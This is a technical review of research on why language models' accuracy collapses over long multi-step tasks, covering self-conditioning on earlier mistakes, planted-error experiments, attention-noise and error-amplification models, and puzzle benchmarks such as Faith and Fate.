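Patil and colleagues attribute the collapse to compounding, and give the example of a 5% error rate per step producing a failure rate of more than 50% by step 12. The correct figure is 46%. No constant step accuracy fits the measured curve. A score of zero on 50 twelve-step problems would be reasonably likely only if step accuracy were below about 79%, but a model with that accuracy would solve only 39% of four-step problems.

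The scores are uncertain. Patil and colleagues report 50 problems at each level, but some of their scores on this test are 25%, which would require 12.5 correct answers. A score of 25% would be possible with four problems per level, but even with so few, GPT-4o Mini's record would be 16 correct answers followed by 32 wrong ones. The chance of that is less than one in a million for any constant step accuracy.

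Such an abrupt change may have a cause other than arithmetic. For example, a limit on response length could cut off the working before the model wrote its answer. This might also explain the result of another of the nine tests, in which all seven models could add up 12 products but none could add up 30. Patil and colleagues instead attribute that result to a limit of the transformer architecture, because the threshold was the same for models of very different sizes.

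The steps in a chain also get harder as it goes on. Repeated multiplication makes the running result larger, up to a limit of 500,000, so an early step may involve a single-digit number and a late one a six-digit number. Accuracy would then fall faster than pⁿ even if the model stayed equally reliable on steps of the same difficulty throughout the chain. Sinha and colleagues' running sum largely avoids this problem because each step adds or subtracts only a small number, so the total grows slowly.

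## How earlier mistakes in the text cause later ones

When a mistake stays in the text, the model may carry the wrong value forward while doing every later step correctly. It may also start making new mistakes more often, an effect Sinha and colleagues named self-conditioning.

### The running-sum experiment

Researchers found that earlier mistakes caused later ones in a running-sum task. On each turn, the model looks up one word's number in a dictionary and adds it to a total. The dictionary has 100 words and stays in the prompt, along with a few worked examples. The model must reply with only the new total.

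Sinha and colleagues ran 100 different sequences on each of seven models: Qwen3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps than smaller ones, even though only the two 4-billion-parameter models ever got the first step wrong.

The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when each step required only looking up numbers or only adding two given numbers. Accuracy fell slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in keeping the total up to date while doing something else.

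Step accuracy, here the share of steps in which the model changed the previous total by the right amount, fell steadily over the run. The models were therefore making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward.

### Rewriting the history

In an ordinary run, the text gets longer as errors accumulate in it, and either could cause the decline in accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The histories were all the same length, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

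With an error-free history, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. This drop was smaller in larger models, and three very large ones that answered without reasoning first (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. Raising the share of wrong answers in the history lowered accuracy in every model, including these three, and making a model bigger did not reduce this effect.

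Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a side effect of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. A model that can infer the required format from a few correct answers can also infer from a string of wrong ones that answers in this text tend to be wrong. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, so greater size probably would not help.

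However, self-conditioning can't explain why even the best of the seven models, Qwen3-32B, failed most of its runs within 15 turns. Task accuracy counts a run as failed from its first mistake, and until then there are no errors for the model to condition on. Self-conditioning adds mistakes to runs that have already failed, which matters when someone could have repaired one mistake but not twenty, or when partly correct work still has some value.

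Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside the laboratory task by reading failed runs from three tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. They judged that 48% of the failures in simulated household tasks resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in online shopping and 20% in general research questions. In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. This evidence is much weaker than the running-sum results because the researchers did not rerun these tasks with the earlier mistakes removed. An agent may repeat a useless search because it lacks a better strategy.

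### Why reasoning models escaped the effect

When Qwen3 models ran in a mode that writes a chain of thought before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same regardless of how much of the history was wrong, even when all of it was.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, which may weaken a model's tendency to continue whatever pattern it finds. The software also deletes the chain of thought from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. When the researchers read the chains of thought, they found that the models did not refer back to their earlier totals. A model that ignores those totals has to add up the whole list again, and wrong totals then can't mislead it. (This sits awkwardly with the scoring rule. If the last total in the history is wrong, a model that answers with the true sum has not changed that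 total by the right amount.)

Prompting Gemma 3 models to write out their steps did not stop them from self-conditioning when their histories contained flawed working. Telling them to recheck their last total helped at first, but the extra text filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while doing it. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when it could see only its most recent turns, which works here because the running sum needs nothing older than the last total.

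In other tasks, removing a model's earlier reasoning can seriously harm its performance. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that scrambles a message into a 128-bit code over 64 rounds. Software tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and copy four 32-bit numbers from call to call. It produced the correct code in 21 of the 34 runs that finished. Another 71 runs on the same service looped, stopped early or were test runs that the researchers abandoned. The model succeeded far less often when the software removed its earlier reasoning.

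Pai and Xian then restored the reasoning word for word, but in the model's visible replies instead of the separate channel gpt-oss uses for its chain of thought. The runs still failed, usually within the first 24 calls. The model evidently processes text differently depending on where it appears. It may also need its earlier reasoning to keep its place in a long procedure, which the running sum doesn't require.

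### Steps completed in a single turn

Sinha and colleagues also gave models the whole list of words in one message and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Large models that had to answer immediately could handle at most six words, while reasoning models could handle far longer lists. The last column converts each result into an average error rate, assuming the rate is constant.

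| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

These figures come from the current version of the paper. The first version gave the same number for Claude 4 Sonnet but only "over 1000" for GPT-5. All four models date from 2025.

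A network could in principle add up a list in parallel, so a future model might do well on this test without getting better at long sequences of steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which theorists believe has no such shortcut. No model could multiply even two matrices without writing out its working, and reasoning again substantially increased the number of matrices models could multiply.

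### Wrong values carried forward

The running sum shows models making new mistakes. Other experiments show a model doing every later step correctly from a wrong starting point.

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with its reasoning mode switched off. For each record, the model had to write a running count of the records, copy a code, add two numbers and repeat a random word. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The running count was never wrong in 20 runs (8,000 steps), but the running sum failed, presumably because adding one is much easier than looking up and adding a two-digit number.

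In another 20 runs, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's own lines at about step 100. In all 20, the model kept counting from the false number and had not corrected itself 20 steps later. It still added one correctly each time, so this is not self-conditioning. When a short reminder of the true count came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

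Serval could also break the count without changing the history, by inserting a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count then went wrong at some point in every run and rarely recovered. The block had no measurable effect on copying codes or adding the two numbers. Irrelevant text therefore seems most harmful to values the model has to carry from one step to the next. A test that marks whole steps right or wrong would not show this difference.

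*Debugging code world models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model trained to predict what a program does as it runs. The task was to follow up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, and accuracy fell sharply with length. In most failures, the model had written a wrong command, such as a swap of the wrong pair, and then followed that command correctly. When given the right commands, it could track the order of the objects for hundreds of steps.

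### Falling accuracy before the first mistake

A model's error rate can also rise when the earlier text contains no errors. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude 4 Sonnet on three simple, repetitive tasks. The models had to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, add two long numbers, and multiply two strings of Pauli operators while keeping track of an overall factor such as −1. Pauli operators are symbols from quantum mechanics that follow a small multiplication table.

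Hou and colleagues rejected the pⁿ law, with its constant and independent errors, for all 19 combinations of model and task that they examined. Accuracy stayed high on short strings, then dropped faster than an exponential. The length at which it reached 50% ranged from 7 to 344 positions, far below the amount of text these models can take in. The researchers fitted the formula

P(all N positions correct) = exp(−β₀ × N × αᴺ⁻¹)

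where β₀ is the error rate on a very short string and α is the factor by which that rate grows with each added position. If α is 1, the rate is constant. The fitted values ran from 1.003 to 1.10. At 1.05, the rate doubles with every 14 positions added to the string. Three other formulas with a similar bend fitted about equally well, so the data establish that the rate rises but not the exact way it does so.

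Hou and colleagues interpret the result as earlier steps affecting the error rate of later ones, but they leave the mechanism open. The measurements can't show that errors are responsible, because the chance of a flawless answer depends only on how the model performs while everything so far is correct. Self-conditioning can't lower task accuracy for the same reason. The extra failures may come from the model losing its place in a long string. Errors could still play a part, since several of the models write hidden reasoning, which may contain mistakes that don't appear in the answer. The researchers also put ten problems in each prompt, so a mistake in one could have affected the next.

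This finding agrees with *LongProc* (2025), an earlier test in which models produced long structured outputs. The error rate per entry generally rose with output length, though Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate stayed roughly constant on two tasks.

To remove the influence of earlier errors, Serval counted only steps with no previous mistake of any kind. Qwen3-8B still became worse at spotting duplicate codes as the ledger grew. On one machine, the error rate rose from 0.1% before step 200 to 1.3% after it, and a second machine gave almost the same figures. Each figure for the later steps is based on only five errors. The task also got harder, because repeats of a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier could appear only late in the run.

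Newer models also do worse on longer sequences. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. In one test, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-step sequences as on short ones. Its score fell less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The benchmark does not separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of longer or harder scenes. The experiments that separate these effects, by planting or removing errors, used models from 2025.

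### Mistakes inserted by someone else

A model often has to continue work that it didn't write, such as a user's half-finished solution or another program's output. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models on school-level word problems from a collection called GSM8K. They gave each model the first few steps of a solution, once in correct form and once altered, and asked it to finish. They tried five kinds of alteration, with 100 problems for each:

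- They changed the result of an equation, as in "3 + 4 = 8".
- They converted a quantity to other units, for example from minutes to seconds.
- They added a false equation and attributed it to the author of the problem.
- They left out steps and asked for the answer straight away.
- They added unnecessary remarks to correct working.

The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns are averages calculated from the published results for each model. The five small models are Ministral 3B and 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, whose size is known only from outside estimates. The eight larger ones include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.2.

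| Alteration | All 13 models | Five small models | Eight larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 18 | 41 | 4 |
| Changed units | 9 | 15 | 4 |
| False claim by the problem's author | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Missing steps | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Unnecessary remarks | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wrong equations did by far the most damage to small models. Ministral 3B's accuracy fell from 80% to 22%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher than with the correct working. With 100 problems, a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. In one problem, the altered working gave 42 + 14 as 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 without pointing out the error. In another, the working contained $40 − $7 = $89, and Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the "typo" and used $33.

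The harm from changed units shrank less as models got larger. Among the larger models, it was as great as the harm from wrong equations, and GPT 5.2 lost eight points. Some of this loss may come from grading rather than faulty reasoning. The altered quantities were often equal to the originals, and some questions don't specify a unit, so a correct answer could be marked wrong because it was in seconds and the answer key was in minutes.

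Aravindan and Kejriwal also fitted a line for each alteration, relating model size to the share of accuracy that models kept. For every tenfold increase in size, this share rose by about 19 percentage points for wrong equations and 6.5 for changed units, but by 3 or less for the others, where even small models did fairly well. The slopes are rough because the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models are guesses. The result for unnecessary remarks may also be too favourable, because in one published example the added text states the age that the question asks for.

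A false statement can cause a mistake even when the model doesn't use it. In one problem, someone does 30 squats and adds 5 each day, and the altered working includes a line saying that the author thinks 40 + 5 = 4. Ministral 8B did not use that equation, but it treated the daily increase as itself growing by 5 and answered 60 instead of 45. This resembles self-conditioning more than a wrong value carried forward, because the error in the text led to a different error. But all these solutions have only 3 to 10 steps, so the experiment can't show whether such disruption builds up over a long derivation.

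### Whether planted and natural mistakes act alike

A model processes its own earlier output in the same way as any other text. If experimenters copied a model's wrong line back into an identical transcript, the model would compute the same probabilities for the next token as it did the first time. In this sense, planted and natural errors must affect later output through the same mechanism. The evidence for self-conditioning depends on this, because Sinha and colleagues planted the errors in the histories they used. However, the errors that experimenters invent may not resemble the ones that models make.

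Serval's results suggest that earlier mistakes can cause later ones. A planted error in the count persisted, and so did most of the errors that Qwen3-8B made by itself when irrelevant text surrounded the records. Serval also tested a single reminder of the true count, given just after the model's first error of its own. In 5 of the 15 runs that could be assessed, the model never wrote the correct count again.

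Models are also probably better at recovering from planted mistakes than from their own. A planted slip such as 42 + 14 = 54 conflicts with arithmetic that a capable model does reliably, while a model's own mistakes tend to come from its weak points, where it is less able to detect them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cites a 2025 comparison of how well three models corrected their own errors without outside help. GPT-3.5 answered 66% of the questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its mistakes. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its mistakes. By contrast, the larger models in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study recovered from nearly all the planted mistakes. This suggests a difference but is not a fair test, because a strong model's few remaining errors fall on the hardest questions.

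Where an error appears could also matter. Pai and Xian found that moving identical text between channels changed how gpt-oss-120b behaved. A model may likewise respond differently to a wrong number in a user's message than to the same number in its own previous reply. Aravindan and Kejriwal had models complete a solution supplied to them, whereas Sinha and colleagues put the errors in the model's own turns.

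Three comparisons would help settle whether earlier mistakes cause later ones. Experimenters could match planted errors to natural ones by size and position, then check whether the next step goes wrong equally often. They could compare the effects of the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply. They could also take a run in which the model made a mistake, correct only that mistake and let the model continue. If it kept failing at the same rate, the cause would be the difficulty of that part of the problem rather than the wrong text.

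## Mathematical models of error growth inside the network

Accuracy often stays near 100% as tasks get longer, then drops over a fairly narrow range of lengths. A constant error rate per step (the pⁿ law) can't produce this shape, because accuracy would then start falling at the first step. Researchers have proposed several mathematical models in which the drop comes from noise from the attention mechanism, the sensitivity of each step to errors in earlier ones, or interactions between all the positions in an answer.

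### Attention noise that crosses a threshold

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, consider repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as adding two long numbers. Each step depends on only a few tokens, such as the two digits and the carry needed to add one column. But attention gives every token some weight, and if the weights are slightly off, each irrelevant token adds a little noise to the result. Longer problems have more irrelevant tokens.

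The derivation rests on four assumptions:

1. On a given task and prompt, the language model behaves like a small transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never makes a mistake. These parameters are the same at every problem length.
2. Before choosing a token, the network computes a vector (a list of numbers). It chooses a wrong token when the distance between this vector and the ideal one exceeds a threshold τ.
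3. The largest such error in a run can point in q independent directions, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong tokens. Over all possible inputs, its size in each direction follows a normal distribution centred on zero.
4. The variance of that distribution is σ²c², where c is the length of the problem and σ is the level of the noise.

The fourth assumption needs justification, because independent noise terms partly cancel and the variance of their sum would grow only in proportion to c. Raju and Netrapalli argue that there is less cancellation in these tasks because the same few digits recur throughout the text, so the network makes the same small error each time a digit appears and the errors add up.

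A run is correct if its largest error stays below the threshold. Writing r for qσ²/τ², the probability of this is

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here γ(s, y) is the integral of tˢ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(s) is the same integral taken to infinity. When q is a whole number, the formula gives the probability that the squares of q independent standard normal variables add up to less than q/(rc²). Only q and the noise parameter r have to be fitted to data.

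When q = 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table shows its values for r = 0.0001, next to a constant-rate law that agrees with it at length 100.

| Length | Attention-noise formula | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

Accuracy is high at length 50 because the noise rarely reaches the threshold. When the noise stays below the threshold, the network still picks the right token, and the next step starts from clean text. Raju and Netrapalli regard this as an advantage of reasoning in written tokens over passing unrounded vectors from one step to the next. In this example, accuracy falls to 50% at a length of about 120. Halving the noise level σ would divide r by four and double that length.

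On very long problems, the formula's predicted accuracy falls more slowly than the constant-rate law's. When c is large, y = q/(2rc²) is close to zero, so e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 over the whole range of the integral, and γ(q/2, y) is approximately y^(q/2) divided by q/2. Accuracy is therefore proportional to y^(q/2), and so to c^(−q). With q = 2, doubling the length divides accuracy by four, as in the last two rows of the table. If the variance grows as c^(2α) instead of c², the exponent becomes −αq. The paper's appendix has this result, but its main text gives −2αq, apparently by mistake.

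### How well the noise formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all of which wrote a chain of thought. There were eight tasks:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one given value and adding another
- choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours
- writing out the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle
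- adding decimal numbers
- adding decimal numbers by a prescribed procedure
- adding binary numbers
- multiplying a long number by 7,869

The curve fitted almost every combination of task and model well. The prompts for the list-choosing task and the puzzle contained a complete algorithm, so the models didn't have to find a method. Raju and Netrapalli therefore offer accumulated noise as an alternative to two other explanations. *Faith and Fate* attributes such failures to a limited ability to compose functions, and a 2025 paper by Apple researchers describes a collapse of reasoning.

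The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all, because the errors were erratic. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro uses different methods for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. When the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure, Pro's accuracy followed the curve. This supports their explanation, although the new prompt also made the model write out more of its work.

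The interpretation of q is less well supported than the fit. On repeated multiplication and addition, the fitted value was 13.9 for Flash and 1.0 for Pro, although both models had the same set of possible wrong answers. For Pro on addition by the prescribed procedure, q was 0.56, which can't be a number of directions. The data also don't determine how the noise adds up. Independent noise, with α = 1/2, fits about as well on average as α = 1, and the best single value of α is 0.74. Raju and Netrapalli chose α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q that are easier to interpret.

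They also tried to reduce the noise by changing the prompt. For multiplication, they told Flash to write each number as a polynomial, with a power of x marking each digit's place. They hoped these labels would help attention find the right digits. Accuracy improved a lot, and the fitted length at which Flash was right half the time rose from about 8 digits to about 17, compared with 12 for Pro on the original prompt. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the new procedure also broke the multiplication into smaller written steps.

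### Errors passed from step to step

In the noise formula, an error disappears unless it is large enough to change a token. *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each step as a vector that can be slightly wrong and examines how far a small error spreads.

A Jacobian, which is a matrix of sensitivities, measures how a small change in one step affects a later step. For example, multiplying a small change in step 3 by the Jacobian of step 7 with respect to step 3 gives the resulting change in step 7. The norm of the Jacobian is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change.

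Let Eₜ be the error at step t when the model reads its own earlier steps. Let eₜ be the fresh error, which the model would make at step t even if all the earlier steps were correct. For small errors,

Eₜ ≈ eₜ + Jₜ,₁E₁ + Jₜ,₂E₂ + … + Jₜ,ₜ₋₁Eₜ₋₁

where Jₜ,ᵢ is the Jacobian of step t with respect to step i. This is a linear approximation, so it leaves out terms that depend on the squares of the errors.

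In the simplest case, errors are single numbers, and each step depends only on the one before and multiplies its error by the same factor g. Then Eₜ = eₜ + gEₜ₋₁. If the model makes a fresh error of 1 at each of 50 steps, the final error is 1 + g + g² + … + g⁴⁹, which is about 1,160 when g is 1.1, exactly 50 when g is 1, and about 10 when g is 0.9. Over 50 further steps, a single error of 1 would grow to about 117 when g is 1.1 and shrink to about 0.005 when g is 0.9. The running sum from earlier sections has a factor of 1, because a total that is 10 too high stays 10 too high if the model makes no other mistakes.

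A language model can read all its earlier steps, so an error can reach the last step by many routes. It might pass from step 3 directly to step 7, or go through step 5 on the way. Li and colleagues multiply the norms along each route and add up the products for all routes from step t to the final step T. The result is the amplification factor ρₜ. Their bound is

|L − L*| ≤ C₁ Σ ρₜεₜ + (C₁C₂/2) Σ ρₜ(D₁ + … + Dₜ₋₁)²

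L is the average loss, a measure of how wrong the output is, at the final step when the model reads its own steps. L* is the same loss when it reads correct steps. The largest fresh error at step t is εₜ, and the largest total error at step i is Dᵢ. C₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the output, and C₂ limits how fast the Jacobian changes with the input. The first sum runs from step 1 to T − 1 and the second from step 2 to T, with ρ_T set to 1. The harm from the model reading its own steps is at most the sum of the fresh errors, each multiplied by its amplification factor, plus a correction for errors too large for the linear approximation.

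Low sensitivity to each individual step doesn't guarantee that errors stay small, because an error can reach a later step by many routes. Suppose each step depends on every earlier step with a norm of only 0.1. Every direct link then shrinks an error tenfold, but the sum over all routes grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and reaches about 11 after 50 steps.

Some procedures shrink their errors. Li and colleagues prove that certain one-layer transformers can learn to estimate hidden coefficients by gradient descent, a method that moves an estimate closer to the right answer at each step. If one estimate is slightly off, later steps reduce the error. Many derivations don't correct errors this way, since a wrong line in an algebraic argument doesn't make the next line any more likely to return to the correct argument.

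### Testing the bound and reducing the amplification

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three small models to carry out algorithms on networks of 10 points. One of the algorithms was Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths. The table compares the measured difference between L and L* on this task with the bound, after five steps.

| Model | Measured difference | Bound | Bound divided by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
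| Qwen-1.5B | 0.83 | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2B | 2.11 | 320,000 | 150,000 |
| Llama-1B | 1.84 | 4.3 million | 2.3 million |

For Gemma and Llama, the bound is far too loose to predict the size of the error. It was still somewhat useful for comparisons, because it ranked three training methods in the same order as the measured differences did.

Li and colleagues report that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but five steps are too few to establish this. For Qwen, the measured difference was 0.08, 0.25, 0.47 and 0.83 at two, three, four and five steps. The quadratic formula 0.052(T − 1)², where T is the number of steps, closely matches these values, giving 0.05, 0.21, 0.47 and 0.83.

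The bound also requires an output that varies smoothly, so Li and colleagues represented each output as a weighted average of all the tokens the model might write next. In normal use a model picks one token, and that choice either removes a small error completely or turns it into a wrong token. The weighted average leaves out both effects.

Li and colleagues try to lower the amplification factor in two ways. They train the model on a random selection of the intermediate steps, which leaves fewer steps for errors to pass through but makes each remaining step harder. They also round the model's weights to between one and four bits during training, which they expect to make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input.

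The paper reports an average improvement of 3.5% over other methods on seven tasks, and 8.2% on inputs 10% longer than those in training. The published scores give average gains of about 2.6 and 3.5 percentage points, respectively, over the best competing method for each task. When the inputs were 20% longer than those in training, every method scored below 25% on the graph tasks.

It is less clear that lower amplification explains the gains. On Dijkstra's algorithm, another method for finding shortest paths, one-bit weights cut the summed amplification factor from 34.4 to 9.3 and raised accuracy from 73.1% to 76.2%, even though the fresh errors got larger. The theory predicts this result. On Bellman–Ford, one-bit weights also gave the lowest amplification, but accuracy fell from 75.3% to 69.6% because the fresh errors grew too much. Four-bit weights gave the best accuracy on Bellman–Ford,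 80.3%. They reduced the fresh errors by 22% but the amplification factor by only 6%, so most of that gain probably came from better individual steps.

### The Sequence Accuracy Rate and interacting positions

In the tests described earlier, Hou and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that errors occur independently at a constant rate for all 19 combinations of model and task. They measured the Sequence Accuracy Rate, the share of answers that are correct at every position. This is the same as task accuracy if each position counts as a step.

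The evidence against the constant-rate law is strong. Hou and colleagues compared formulas using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The constant-rate law scored 35 to 1,600 points worse than their own formula, and a gap of 10 is usually enough to discard a formula. Because they put ten problems in each prompt, they also adjusted for the tendency of answers in the same reply to be right or wrong together. In the task of multiplying strings of Pauli operators, 100 answers carried only about as much information as 20 independent ones.

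The data aren't enough to identify the right replacement. A stretched exponential, in which the logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of the length, scored best on 14 of the 19 curves. The formula that Hou and colleagues adopted scored best on three, and a logistic curve on two. The choice makes little difference to the estimated length at which accuracy falls to 50%, since the formulas' estimates agreed to within 15%.

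To explain the shape, Hou and colleagues borrow a model from the physics of magnets. Each position in the answer is either right or wrong. The prompt pushes every position towards being right, while random links between pairs of positions push some pairs to match and others to differ. Ten positions have 45 pairs and a hundred have 4,950. The disturbance from the links therefore grows roughly with the square of the length N, while the push from the prompt grows only in proportion to N. When the links are weak, this gives approximately

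ln(accuracy) = −aN − bN²

where a depends on the strength of the push and b mainly on the strength of the links. Without the second term, this is the pⁿ law.

The model produces a sudden drop only because Hou and colleagues assume that the links between tokens stay equally strong however long the answer is. Physicists normally make the links weaker as the system grows, and when Hou and colleagues did the same, they found no sudden drop. Their links also work in both directions, although in a language model a later token can't affect an earlier one. They present the model as a description of the pattern in the data and don't claim to identify the mechanism inside the network.

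Their formula predicts that splitting a problem into shorter pieces should improve accuracy if the error rate rises with length. If errors are independent, splitting it in two gains nothing, because the chance that both halves are right is p^(N/2) × p^(N/2) = pᴺ. Hou and colleagues tested this by having two Gemini models multiply Pauli strings in pieces and then join the results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the length at which accuracy fell to 50% increased from about 80 without splitting to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three.

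Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 39 to 71 and 77, but only when the scoring ignored the overall factor (such as −1) that the model must combine across the pieces. When the scoring included this factor, Flash got the wrong result when joining 18% of its correct sets of two pieces and 24% of its correct sets of three. Splitting therefore helps only if the model can recombine the pieces reliably.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

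The middle of the accuracy curve doesn't distinguish the noise formula from the formula of Hou and colleagues. One measure of the drop's steepness is the distance between the lengths at which accuracy is 80% and 20%, divided by the length at which it is 50%. A constant error rate gives 2.0. Hou and colleagues measured values from 0.61 to 1.55. The noise formula gives 1.1 when q is 2 and 0.68 when q is 4, whatever the value of r, and both values are within that range.

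The two formulas diverge at greater lengths. In the next table, all three curves match at lengths 50 and 100. The middle column uses Hou and colleagues' formula with an error rate that grows by about 5% per position, a typical value among those they fitted.

| Length | Attention-noise formula | Growing error rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
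| 150 | 36% | 0.02% | 5% |
| 200 | 22% | practically 0 | 0.2% |

In this example, a few hundred problems of length 150 would be enough to distinguish an accuracy of one third from an accuracy of one twentieth. The comparison must use the same prompts for both formulas because the existing results conflict. Raju and Netrapalli found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on ordinary addition were erratic, but Hou and colleagues obtained a curve for the same model and task that fell faster than an exponential. The bound from Li and colleagues can't be included in this comparison because it gives an upper limit on the loss and doesn't predict accuracy.

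Splitting very long problems would provide another test. With r = 0.0001 and q = 2, the noise formula implies that splitting a problem in two helps up to a length of about 350 and does harm beyond it. At length 1,000, a single attempt would succeed 1.0% of the time, while two halves would both succeed only 0.15% of the time. Under a growing error rate, the advantage of splitting keeps increasing with length. (Both predictions assume that the halves fail independently and that joining them causes no errors.)

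Experimenters could also give a model the same problems several times. In Raju and Netrapalli's theory, success depends on the input, not on the random sampling of tokens. A model that solves half the problems of a certain length should therefore solve the same half on each attempt. If the failures were random, the model would fail on different problems each time.

Researchers can separate attention noise from the effect of earlier errors by replacing a model's intermediate steps with correct ones. This would remove the harm that Li and colleagues describe, because there would be no earlier errors to amplify, but attention noise would remain. Sinha and colleagues' experiment with artificial histories is close to this test. Its results suggest that both effects were present in the smaller models, but that attention noise mattered little over 100 turns in the three very large ones.

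None of these tests measures attention directly. Raju and Netrapalli inferred the noise from the models' answers. However, the weights of DeepSeek-R1 are public, so researchers could measure how much attention the model gives to irrelevant digits. If the theory is right, that amount should rise with the length of the problem and be unusually high just before the model writes a wrong digit.

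## Puzzle experiments and the dispute over collapsing accuracy

Two papers did much to spread the idea that language models fail abruptly once a problem passes a certain size. *Faith and Fate* (2023) tested GPT-4 and older models, and Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) tested reasoning models. Both used puzzles of adjustable size. Their results started a dispute over whether the models had stopped reasoning or were only making slips in very long answers.

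### Problems drawn as graphs

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used three tasks: multiplying whole numbers, solving logic grids, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum with no two next to each other. It represented each problem as a computation graph, where each value in the calculation is a point and arrows run to it from the values that produce it.

Take 7 × 49. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, which splits into a digit to write down (3) and a carry (6). Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, and adding the carry gives 34. Joining 34 and 3 gives 343. Counting the input digits 7, 4 and 9, the graph has nine points. Its depth is the number of arrows on the longest route from an input to the answer, here four (9 → 63 → 6 → 34 → 343). Dividing the points by the depth gives the average parallelism, 2.25, a rough measure of how many values the solver has to handle side by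 side. (The graphs in the paper split the steps more finely.)

Accuracy fell steeply as the graphs grew. The table shows the share of correct products when the prompt contained a few solved examples without the intermediate steps.

| Digits | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 1 | 95% | 96% | 80% |
| 2 × 2 | 98% | 99% | 88% |
| 3 × 3 | 56% | 58% | 9% |
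| 4 × 4 | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| 5 × 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a summary of the work, Dziri (2023) reports that examples with full working raised GPT-4's accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 59% to 92%, but accuracy on much larger problems stayed near zero.

Models have since become far better at multiplying long numbers. When Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it correctly multiplied a 12-digit number by a 4-digit one about half the time.

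### Evidence for matching familiar patterns

To test whether more training would fix the problem, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions, covering nearly every combination of small numbers. It then answered new questions of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions gave the same result, as did training it far past the point where its accuracy stopped improving. That extended training cost $50,000 for the questions without worked solutions.

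They proposed that the models solve problems by recognising pieces of calculation they have seen before. To test this, they counted how often each value in the model's working, together with everything that led to it, appeared in the training data. These pieces appeared there much more often for problems the model answered correctly than for problems it got wrong. This is only a correlation, and it would also appear if the most common pieces were the easier ones.

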